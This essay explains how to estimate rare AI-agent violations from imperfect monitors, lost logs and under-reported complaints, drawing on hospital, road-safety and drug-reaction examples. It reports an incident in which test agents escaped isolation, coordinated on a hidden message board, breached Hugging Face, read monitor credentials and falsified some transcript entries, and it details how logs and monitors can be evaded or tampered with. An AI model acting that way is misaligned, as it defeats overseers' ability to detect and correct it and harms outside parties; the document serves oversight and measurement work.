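In the agent service, 53 flags in 500,000 logs give *f* = 0.000106. The formula then gives (0.000106 − 0.0001) / 0.5999, or 1 violation in 100,000 tasks, which is correct. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. Suppose the monitor's real false-flag rate is 1.1 in 10,000 instead of 1. It then flags about 58 logs, and a company that still assumes 1 in 10,000 would calculate nearly three times as many violations as there are. If the real rate is 0.9 in 10,000, the monitor flags 48 logs and the formula gives a negative number of violations.

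Chance causes trouble even when the error rates are exactly right. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected estimate from *n* observations when the error rates are known:

*f* (1 − *f*) / (*n* × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²)

For one week of the agent service, this gives an estimate of 20 violating events with a standard error of about 49. The company can get a much more precise estimate by having people check every flag, only 53 a week. If the reviewers make no mistakes, their checks remove the false flags, and the formula reduces to dividing the confirmed share by the sensitivity. The estimate is still 20, but the standard error falls to about 12.

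The error rates are usually estimates too, which adds uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues work through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had been positive for 208 of 221 infected people and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the survey is compatible with anything from almost no infections to nearly twice the observed rate. About four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study.

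The correction also becomes unstable when the denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is close to zero. It is zero when the monitor flags violating and harmless tasks equally often, in which case its flags carry no information. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)². The denominator is 0.144 for the LLM judge in *SafetyDrift*, so its corrected estimate would have about 48 times the variance of a perfect monitor's, given the same number of runs and the same share flagged. Fiedler also cites an epidemiology study in which the corrected estimate could have a larger average error than the uncorrected one.

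No correction can help if the monitor flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or less, whatever the true rate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for their company's clients. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic check meant to stop faulty behaviour reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of conversations, an LLM judge had written notes about many such defects, but the company had never connected the judge's scores to the check. Measuring the judge's sensitivity alone would not have revealed this, so a company should measure sensitivity for the whole path from event to count.

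An error rate measured well in one setting may not apply in another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating a judge's error rates from a calibration dataset, then correcting the results with the Rogan-Gladen formula. Reusing these rates would save work, but Fiedler found that they can differ widely between the models under evaluation. When one LLM judged two models' answers to the same biology questions, its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.53 for one model and 0.18 for the other. In simulated comparisons of two models, correcting both with the same error rates could be less accurate than not correcting at all.

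The agent company would make this mistake if it kept using the old detection rate of 15% after the model update lowered that rate. It would divide its three confirmed alerts by 15% and again estimate 20 violations, when there were 60.

Pinterest tries to avoid the problem by sending human reviewers a random subsample of each day's items, drawn the same way as the main sample. It applies the correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the difference between the model and human reviewers is large enough to look like a real trend. By this rule, the agent company should never rely on uncorrected flags, because its false-flag rate is about 94% of its measured flag rate.

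### Three counts of harm in the same hospital records

Sensitivity is hard to measure because somebody has to find the events that the monitor missed. A hospital study shows how much the result depends on where the reference total comes from. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, applied three detection methods to the same 795 patient records, drawn at random from adults admitted in October 2004 to three large US hospitals with strong patient safety programmes. They defined an adverse event as an unintended injury, caused at least in part by medical care, that led to extra monitoring, treatment or hospital care, or to death.

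The first method was the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems, in which staff report incidents. The second was a US government agency's Patient Safety Indicators, which search the codes that hospitals assign at discharge. The third was the Global Trigger Tool, in which nurses and pharmacists look through a patient's chart for triggers, such as an abnormal laboratory result or an antidote. When they find one, they investigate whether the patient was harmed, and a physician has to sign off on the result.

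Classen and colleagues counted 393 adverse events. The trigger tool found 354, the Patient Safety Indicators 35 and voluntary reports 4. About a third of the admissions involved at least one event.

The 393 events are the pooled findings of the methods being compared. Classen and colleagues write that the three methods combined detected 393 events, and the methods' counts of 354, 35 and 4 add up to that total. The counts also add up within each severity category. Sharek (2012), in *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy for Patient Safety*, instead writes that expert chart review detected the 393 events and that the trigger tool identified 354 of them, which would make the total an independent reference.

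The published counts for each method add up exactly to the total, so either no two methods found the same event, or the researchers credited each event to only one method. They don't explain which. For example, of the eight events in the category for deaths, four are listed under the trigger tool and four under the Patient Safety Indicators. If two methods did find some of the same events, at least one of them found more than its published count.

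Pooling the methods also overstates their sensitivity, because the total leaves out every event that all three missed. If there were 100 such events, the trigger tool's sensitivity would be 354 of 493, or 72%, instead of 90%. With only one method, the measured sensitivity would always be 100%. Classen and colleagues think their count is probably a minimum, since staff do not document every injury and studies that observe care directly find more.

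The researchers had a better reference at one hospital, where a physician-led team separately reviewed all of the patients' records, including their longer health histories. The researchers compared the methods with this review patient by patient and added a fourth method, the Utah/Missouri classification, which uses many more diagnostic codes than the Patient Safety Indicators.

| Method, at one hospital | Sensitivity for patients with an adverse event | Specificity |
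|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 94.9% | 100% |
| Utah/Missouri classification | 46.6% | 90.1% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Voluntary reports | 0% | 100% |

Voluntary reporting had perfect specificity at this hospital only because it identified nobody. The sensitivity figures count patients instead of events, so a method that finds one of a patient's three injuries gets full credit for that patient. The organisation that developed the trigger tool paid for part of the study, and all the authors had ties to it. This is a reason for caution about the exact figure of 94.9%, but it can hardly explain a tenfold gap between methods. A hospital that relied on staff reports would have had almost no information about how often patients were harmed.

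The trigger method's error rates also vary between settings. In *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, triggers for drug reactions had a sensitivity of 97.2% but a specificity of only 47.3%. *Predictive Power of the "Trigger Tool" for the detection of adverse events* cites a sensitivity of 86.0% and a specificity of 93.6% for general surgery. The triggers, patients and reference reviews differed, so neither pair of figures applies to trigger tools in general.

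### Estimating misses without a reference standard

Often no method is accurate enough to count as the truth. *The Global Trigger Tool: A review of the evidence* concludes that the accuracy of trigger tools cannot be reliably established because there is no true gold standard for adverse events.

Reading some of the cases that the monitor did not flag partly solves this problem. The antifungal researchers read 164 records that had no trigger and found four drug reactions. They needed this step to calculate sensitivity. Walter points out in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited to Positive Results* that doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only after a positive test. Similarly, the agent company's reviewers read only flagged logs, but reading a few unflagged ones would not solve the problem. Only 2 of the 499,947 unflagged logs contain a violation,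 so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them a week would find one about every five years.

Double review shows how much reviewers miss. In *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients*, a second screening of the same records found triggers in 20 cases where the first had found none, and those cases contained five adverse events. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read 80 of their test conversations. The two agreed in 72 (90%) on whether there was a defect. Because defects were uncommon, they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. Cohen's kappa accounts for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.61.

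A company can't tell from agreement alone how many events both reviewers missed, but it can estimate the number with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

In the 80 conversations, one reader flagged 15, the other flagged 9, and they had 8 in common. The second reader therefore found 8 of the first reader's 15, or 53%. If she found 53% of all defects, and found 9, there were about 17. In general, if the two detectors find *a* and *b* events and have *m* in common, the estimated total is

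*a* × *b* / *m*

The readers flagged 16 different conversations between them, so the estimate suggests that both missed about one more. Zhang and colleagues count only seven of the eight disagreements as defects that one reader missed, so the true figure may be slightly lower. The same calculation is not possible with the hospital study's published counts, because they do not show how many events two methods both found.

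The formula assumes that the two detectors are independent, meaning that the second is equally likely to find an event whether or not the first found it. Two readers can violate this assumption without speaking to each other, because some defects are easier to see. Suppose there are 40 defects, 20 easy and 20 hard, and each reader finds 75% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each finds 17 defects, and they have between 11 and 12 in common. The formula then gives about 25 defects instead of 40.

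The agent company could try this with customer complaints as its second detector. At the assumed limit, 400 violating events occur over 20 weeks. The monitor and the reviewers find 60 of them. Suppose complaints lead the company to 40. If the two detectors are independent, about 6 events should be found by both, and the formula gives 60 × 40 / 6 = 400. The company would also learn that the monitor caught 6 of the 40 violations that customers noticed, or 15%, which is its real sensitivity for all violating events.

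But this estimate depends on a handful of shared events. If chance had produced 4 of them instead of 6, the company would have estimated 600 violations, and with 9 it would have estimated about 270. The estimate can also be too high or too low if the monitor and the customers don't detect events independently. If both notice deleted files more readily than files the agent merely read, they will have more events in common and the estimate will be too low. If reviewers undo flagged actions before customers notice them, the two will have fewer events in common and the estimate will be too high.

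A third detector, such as an occasional audit by a different team, would let the company check whether pairs of detectors overlap more than they should. It wouldn't reveal violations that none of the three can detect. The company can also plant violating events and count how many the monitor flags, but this measures the catch rate only for the kinds of violation the company thinks to plant.

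## How does one know that the monitor sees what it should?

When the monitor reports few violations in a week, the agent company may have had few, or it may have failed to record them. To tell which, the company has to check whether every task leaves a record, which records the monitor reads, and whether anyone, including the agent, could have changed the records before the monitor read them.

### Does every task leave a record?

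Even if just 0.1% of the agent's tasks leave no log, 2,000 tasks a week go unseen, while the safety case permits only 20 violating events.

A simple check on a logging system is a heartbeat, a short message that the software sends at fixed intervals, say once a minute, even when there is nothing to report. If the messages stop, the company knows that the logger has stopped and doesn't mistake the silence for good behaviour. A heartbeat detects only complete outages, though. If the agent gets a new tool that writes no logs, the heartbeat continues. The heartbeat also has to take the same route as the real records, because otherwise it can arrive while they get lost.

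Sequence numbers reveal smaller losses. The logger numbers each task's records, so if 417 and 419 arrive without 418, the company can see that it lost one. But a gap shows up only when a later record arrives, so if a task crashes after record 417, the numbers look complete. The logger therefore needs to write a closing record that gives the total, and the company should treat any task without one as cut short.

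Neither check finds a task that never reached the logger. To detect missing tasks, the company needs a count from a system that doesn't depend on the logger, such as billing. If the billing system shows 2,000,000 tasks and the log store holds 1,998,000, then 2,000 are missing. The totals can agree by accident if the log store has lost some tasks and saved others twice, so matching tasks one by one is better. The company can check single actions the same way. For example, a customer's file server keeps its own list of deletions, and if the agent made a deletion on that list that isn't in the agent's log, the log is missing a record.

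Investigators did this kind of matching after an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they exchanged messages on an improvised board. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then examined the agents' behaviour.

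METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the main board with more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it, so counting agents alone would have made the records look more complete than they were. Most transcripts lacked some of their agent's actions, partly because the isolated computers in which the agents worked had reset, and an unknown fraction seemed to break off early.

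A sample of 100 also leaves much uncertainty. If the investigators had found 92 of the 100 messages, for example, the true share could be from about 85% to 96%. And they sampled only the main board. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the same internal software service, an estimate METR found plausible but did not examine carefully. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services.

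Records can also go missing after a company has stored them. One of the AI agents METR used to analyse the transcripts left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The agent company should therefore compare counts at every step: tasks in the billing system, logs in the store, logs the monitor opened and logs it finished reading.

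### What missing records can hide

When some records are missing, the company can still calculate the lowest and highest violation rates that fit its data. Let *m* be the share of tasks without a log and *q* the violation rate among tasks that have one. If none of the missing tasks was a violation, the overall rate *p* is *q*(1 − *m*). If all of them were, it is higher by *m*. So

*q*(1 − *m*) ≤ *p* ≤ *q*(1 − *m*) + *m*

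With *m* at 0.1% and *q* at 1 in 100,000, the true rate lies between 1 in 100,000 and about 1 in 990. The upper end is 101 times the limit in the safety case. Reading more logs or buying a better monitor would not lower the upper end much, because it would still be *m* even if the company found no violations. To prove the assumption from the logs alone, the company would have to lose fewer than 20 tasks a week.

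The worst case is rarely realistic, since it requires every lost task to be a violation. The likely number of lost violations depends on why the records are missing. If the logger drops one task in a thousand at random, for instance because of a brief network fault, the lost tasks should resemble the others. They would then contain 0.02 violations a week, or about one a year, and the company could ignore them.

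But software often loses records when something goes wrong. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may delete its own log with it, and one that overloads a server may crash the logger. If 1 in 100 of the lost tasks is a violation, they contain 20 violating events a week. That doubles the total to 40, but the company still confirms three alerts on average.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver watching the road. One of its examples, with invented numbers, can show how much a single lost record matters. A car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. If the sensors fail independently, the car should fail to react about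 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters.

Suppose there was one more encounter, in which two sensors missed the pedestrian. The car would have failed once in 1,001 encounters, about 90 times the calculated rate, and the event would cast doubt on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. But the engineers would never see it, because the recorder starts only when two sensors agree, so the failure they were trying to measure would also keep the car from recording it.

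The company can learn more about its lost tasks by reconstructing some of them from other sources, such as its customers' systems. If it reconstructs 300 randomly chosen lost tasks and finds no violation, it can be 95% confident that at most 1 in 100 lost tasks is a violation. That still allows up to 20 hidden violations a week. Lowering that limit to 2 a week would require reconstructing about 3,000 tasks. It usually takes less work to repair the logger and to count every task that ends without a closing record as a possible violation until someone has looked at it.

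### Which logs should the monitor read?

The agent company's monitor picks logs at random, and each log has the same known chance of selection, so dividing a count from the sample by that chance gives an estimate of the total across all logs. But most of the logs it reviews come from tasks that could hardly do any harm.

Suppose that 5% of tasks, or 100,000 a week, use tools that can delete or send data, and that 16 of the 20 violating events happen in these tasks. With the same budget of 500,000 logs, the company could read the logs of all 100,000 risky tasks and of 400,000 of the other 1,900,000 (about 21%). It would then confirm about 10 violations a week instead of 3.

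The agent hasn't changed, so comparing this 10 with the old 3 would mislead the company. To estimate the total number of violating events, the company has to weight each confirmed alert by 1 divided by the chance that the monitor read that log. An alert from a risky task counts once, and one from an ordinary task counts 4.75 times. On average the weighted total is 12, and dividing it by the monitor's 60% catch rate gives 20, the correct number.

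| Logs the monitor reads each week | Logs read | Confirmed alerts | False flags | Standard error of the estimate of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random quarter | 500,000 | 3 | 50 | 12 |
| All risky tasks and 21% of the others | 500,000 | 10 | 50 | 8 |
| Every log | 2,000,000 | 12 | 200 | 6 |

In this example, choosing which tasks to read by risk gives most of the benefit of reading everything at a quarter of the cost. The danger is that the risk ranking may be wrong. Suppose a model update adds 40 violating events a week, all in tasks that the company considers ordinary. If the monitor reads 21% of these tasks, the company confirms about five more alerts a week and will probably notice. If it reads 1%, the company confirms about one more a month. If it reads none, weighting can't correct the estimate, because there are no alerts from these tasks to weight.

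Reading everything avoids the problem but takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. To limit this, OpenAI monitors in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it generates, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. Only the small detectors examine everything. A developer that works this way should also send the investigators a random sample of what the detectors let through, or it won't learn what they miss.

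People can review every case only when the cases are few and easy to find. For example, an operator of driverless vehicles could review every minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which a vehicle that can't continue safely brings itself to a stop, because the vehicle records each one. This review needs no sampling weights because it includes every recorded manoeuvre. But it would miss problems the vehicle didn't detect, such as a pedestrian in its path.

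Whatever the method, a company can select only from the logs it can read. Users may have opted out of having people or software look at their data. Business customers may have contracts that forbid the provider from keeping logs, or may run the agent on their own servers. Many companies also leave out their own staff's use and test runs because they associate monitoring with customers.

These groups often differ from everyone else. Suppose business customers account for 30% of the agent's tasks and the company can't read their logs. These customers give the agent more access, so it exceeds its scope three times as often on their tasks. The company reads a quarter of the remaining logs, finds violations at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and estimates 20 a week across the whole service. The real number is 32. The company monitors 17.5% of all tasks, though it may report 25%, and it monitors none of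 the business tasks, where violations are most common. A company that reports coverage should therefore give the denominator and list what it excluded before sampling.

The Hugging Face investigation had a similar limit. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later gave them 1,196 from agents that had used the main board, including some they already had. Choosing transcripts this way made sense for studying the attack, but it can't show how often the rest of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests misbehaved without using the board.

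METR checked what one of its own filters left out. The filter kept 1.2 million of the 20 million entries in the copied board, those with a prefix that agents consistently put before their messages. METR and an OpenAI researcher then examined the other 18.8 million and found that they did not look like intentional communication.

### Could anyone have changed the records?

Append-only storage accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. Many systems add a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from a record's contents and the previous record's fingerprint. Anyone who edits an old record must recompute every later fingerprint to hide the edit, and the company can still detect the change by comparing the latest fingerprint with a copy kept somewhere else. These measures don't detect records that were false when the logger wrote them.

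For this reason, an agent shouldn't write its own log. The company can have separate software record each action on its way from the agent to the tool, under an account that the agent can't use. The monitor, its settings and its passwords need the same protection.

Evidence is harder to interpret when this separation is in doubt, as in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI copied the message board's contents on 20 July, but agents had gained administrator access to the system storing them by 19 July. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed, and it considered material changes to the copy unlikely. It could not rule them out, partly because it had no transcripts from the period of that later break-in.

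METR estimates that agents deliberately falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications it found were all small experiments and easy to spot. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if those logs are different records from the transcripts.

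Both also rely on attempts that someone detected, so they would miss an agent that had erased every trace. METR argues that complete erasure is so far beyond the small experiments it saw that it would expect to have seen some attempts in between. This is a reasonable argument for the days its transcripts cover, but it gives little information about later days.

A monitor's credentials can also be exposed. OpenAI lists sensor credentials for its own cybersecurity monitoring tool among the secrets that agents read on 19 July. After such an exposure, a company has to ask whether a monitor that raises no alerts is still working.

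Matching records from different systems also requires clocks that agree. If the file server's clock runs ten minutes ahead of the agent's log, the company may blame a deletion on the wrong task. The transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. They could then reconstruct the order of events, though METR warns that the times in its charts may be slightly off.

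Each record should also carry version tags for the model, the monitor and the rule that selected the log for reading. The tags would have shown the day the old measurement stopped applying, so the company would have known to measure again. They would not have revealed that the model update lowered the monitor's catch rate.

### How much do AI developers monitor?

AI developers have published little about how much of their agents' activity they monitor. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally. METR's resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

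The report's executive summary gives no monitoring share for any of the four companies. Each company could have non-public information about itself removed, and could have left the exercise without any announcement. METR says it also tried not to invite safety comparisons between companies. METR may have needed to accept these terms to get access, but readers can't tell from the summary which company monitors more of its agents.

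According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), before the incident the company had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered "many" of its frontier training runs and "a significant majority of internal coding agent usage". A significant majority could be 70% or 95%, and it refers only to coding. The monitors did not run on the evaluations in which the incident happened, so a metric that counted their alerts would have shown zero from those evaluations while some 700 agents attacked another company.

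OpenAI's accounts of its earlier monitoring coverage don't fully agree. On 18 August, it wrote that monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered its highest-risk workloads. In its technical report eight days later, it described the focus as internal coding rather than research workloads. On either account, OpenAI concentrated on the work it thought most dangerous, and the incident came from work its monitors did not cover. Even a small random sample of the remaining workloads would have given it some chance of detecting the problem.

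OpenAI did have other monitors, which watched its network and accounts instead of the agents' reasoning, and several went off. Staff had also seen warning signs. The technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or monitors picked up | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
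| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced it to an evaluation and found the message board, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the shared software service failed | Responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
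| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

So there were enough records. In June, responders had a correct alert, traced it to the right evaluation and let it continue. Better logging would not have changed that decision, but a monitor that read the agents' reasoning might have, because it could have shown the responders what the agents were trying to do.

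Records from outside OpenAI then helped to establish what had happened. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another provider. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face kept these records itself, so they didn't depend on OpenAI's logging.

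OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This supports the view that the main gap was coverage. It is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, because OpenAI already knew the answer to the case it tested. OpenAI says it used hindsight from its investigation to make the monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. METR did not assess how effective the safeguards were, so the claim rests on OpenAI's own testing.

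In August, OpenAI made chain-of-thought monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model then in development, the rule covers every use with tools. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. The rule would have covered at least the July evaluations of Sol, one of the two models involved. It doesn't cover models less capable than Sol, or the use of Sol outside training and evaluation, although OpenAI's goal is to cover every workload with access to tools.

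A rule that all such runs must have a monitor doesn't show that they do. OpenAI could check by comparing the list of runs its computing clusters started with the list of runs for which the monitor produced a result. If it published both totals each quarter, with a breakdown of the runs that had no monitor, outsiders could track coverage more precisely than they can from a phrase such as "significant majority".

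## What can be read from a metric that depends on people reporting?

Some of the agent's violations are discovered only when a customer notices them. The logs may show that the agent shared a folder, but only the customer knows that it went to the wrong supplier. Companies therefore also count complaints, incident reports from staff and press stories. These counts depend on people, who can overlook an event or choose not to report it.

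### Events and the chance of a report

Let *V* be the number of violating events in a week and *w* the probability that someone reports any one of them. The average number of reports is

*R* = *V* × *w*

In the agent service, complaints lead the company to 2 of the 20 violating events in an average week, so *w* is 10%. But the company sees only the 2 reports, which fit 20 events with a 10% chance of a report, 4 events with a 50% chance, and 200 events with a 1% chance equally well. Counting for longer gives a more precise average for *R* but doesn't separate the number of events from the chance that each is reported.

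| Average week | Violating events | Share that customers report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the assumed limit | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Customers let the agent work overnight | 40 | 5% | 2 |
| The company fixes faults and makes reporting easier | 15 | 30% | 4.5 |

When the agent works overnight, nobody is there to correct it, so it makes more mistakes and fewer people see them. Violations double and the safety assumption fails, but the company still gets two reports a week.

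Reports can also rise while the service gets safer. Suppose an update cuts violations by a quarter, but reports more than double because the company has also added a button for reporting problems and started answering every complaint. With a threshold of four reports a week, the company would investigate this improvement but miss the failure. A manager whose bonus depended on fewer reports could earn it by removing the button.

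### Who reports, and what they leave out

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six steps between a harm and its entry in a public database of AI incidents. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, and someone must make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

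Differences at each step multiply. If one type of event has an 80% chance of passing each of six steps, 26% of such events reach the database. If another type has a 40% chance at each step, only 0.4% do, which makes it 64 times less likely to be counted.

People can only report what they notice. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 AI incidents involving children, and every account came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than from a child. The researchers also expect to have missed many slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, because these rarely produce a reportable event. In the agent service, customers will notice a deleted file much sooner than a confidential file that the agent read without permission.

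Reporting can also harm the reporter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American road safety organisation, says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that some drivers keep a crash from the police to avoid higher insurance premiums. Employees may fear for their jobs, and a company that publishes its own failures may lose customers.

Even serious events can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening skin reaction, usually to a drug. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada had 674 cases over six years, and only 4% reached the national reporting programme.

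The number of reported incidents can change even when the number of actual incidents doesn't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which combines several sources into an index of AI incidents for insurers, warns that people report more incidents when AI gets more attention, whether or not more happen. As AI becomes routine, each failure is also less newsworthy, so incident databases capture fewer of them. The paper suggests that this growing under-reporting probably far outweighs the effect of attention.

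### When a shortfall hides a trend

A metric can miss most events and still show a trend. If the weekly number of reports changes from *R*₁ to *R*₂, then

*R*₂ / *R*₁ = (*V*₂ / *V*₁) × (*w*₂ / *w*₁)

If *w* has not changed, the last factor is 1, and reports rise in the same proportion as events. As with the monitor's catch rate, the company needs to know *w* only when it compares violations with the limit in its safety case.

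If *w* rises and falls for unrelated reasons, such as holidays, the trend becomes noisier, but the company can still read it over a long enough period. It can't if *w* falls because of the same change that makes the assumption fail, as it does when the agent starts working overnight. People may also stop reporting a fault once it becomes common, because they expect it or because nobody acted on their earlier reports.

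*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* shows how this could happen at work. It matched two registers, one with 70,063 injuries and the other with 44,075. Since 31,189 injuries appeared in both, the registers held 82,949 different injuries. Capture-recapture gives an estimate of about 16,000 more that both registers missed. This method assumes that the sources are independent. The researchers adjusted for sex, age and country of birth to make that assumption more plausible, and estimated 13,522 missed injuries.

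Under-reporting was higher among workers in insecure jobs than among those in standard ones (22.6% against 15%), and it rose with the degree of insecurity. A company that cuts costs may replace permanent staff with temporary workers, which may cause more injuries. If these percentages are the shares of injuries that go unreported, a company that replaced its whole workforce this way could have almost 10% more injuries while the number recorded stayed the same.

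### Drug reactions and road injuries

The shortfall is much larger for reactions to drugs. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review covered studies that compared spontaneous reports of adverse reactions with the number known, suspected or expected from monitoring in hospitals and general practices. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* summarises their result as under-reporting "as high as 94%". That figure is probably closer to typical than to the maximum, since the same summary mentions rates above 95% in both hospitals and the community.

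When people report so few events, a small change in their habits changes the count a lot. If doctors went from reporting 6% of reactions to reporting 9%, reports would rise by half even though the drug was as safe as before. If they went from 85% to 88%, reports would rise by less than 4%.

Reporting rates also differ widely between places. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report, compared with 4% of the Canadian patients with toxic epidermal necrolysis. The groups are not identical, but a regulator who compared the number of reports from two such places could mostly be comparing reporting habits.

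Police records of road injuries also have large gaps. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites several studies that checked them against other records. In Queensland, Australia, about two thirds of road injuries had no matching police record. In France, a correction based on an injury registry raised police counts to 3.4 times their original size. In New Zealand, police recorded fewer than two thirds of the vehicle occupants admitted to hospital after a crash, and the share varied with age and injury severity.

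### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Unreported crashes make it harder to tell whether driverless cars crash less often than people. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites an estimate that American drivers left more than half of their crashes in 2019 unreported to the police, including about a third of crashes with injuries. But until June 2025, companies that run driverless cars had to report almost any physical contact to the US road safety regulator. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

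Some researchers correct for this by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total, but the result depends heavily on the estimate. A general estimate is that 60% of crashes that only damage property go unreported. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (2025) estimates that 77% of rear-end crashes of this type go unreported, based on how abruptly vehicles changed speed in reported crashes and the apparent lack of mild ones. The corrected total is 2.5 times the reported number if 60% are missing and 4.3 times if 77% are.

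Teoh and colleagues corrected the driverless count instead. They read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or prominent company name. The 1,692 records described 977 separate incidents. The researchers excluded about a quarter of these incidents, such as those on private property or with a person driving, and judged that people would or might have reported 22% of the remaining 736. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

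This correction reverses the result. The researchers judged only 17 to 19% of incidents with Waymo's driverless cars reportable, so an uncorrected comparison would make the cars look 1.7 to 1.9 times as likely to crash as people. The conclusion therefore depends on three readers' judgement of what a driver would do, although the gap is large enough that moderate errors in that judgement would not close it. The readers settled their disagreements by discussion, and they say the method will not be sustainable as the number of incidents grows.

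The regulator brought its reporting threshold closer to the police threshold in June 2025. The number of company reports should therefore drop from that month, even if the cars drive exactly as before.

### What AI incident databases count

Public databases of AI incidents have similar gaps, and researchers have fewer ways to correct them. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to classify groups of news articles. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218.

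Part of the difference comes from how the databases work. The OECD's monitor may count one incident several times if articles about it appear more than four days apart. In the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors made 84% of the submissions, so its count partly depends on how much time they have. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media, almost always from English-language reports, and concludes that incident data typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur.

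A raw count also depends on how often people report harm and how many people use the system. More use means more harm, even if the system is no worse than before. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these factors in a case study of US users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
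|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
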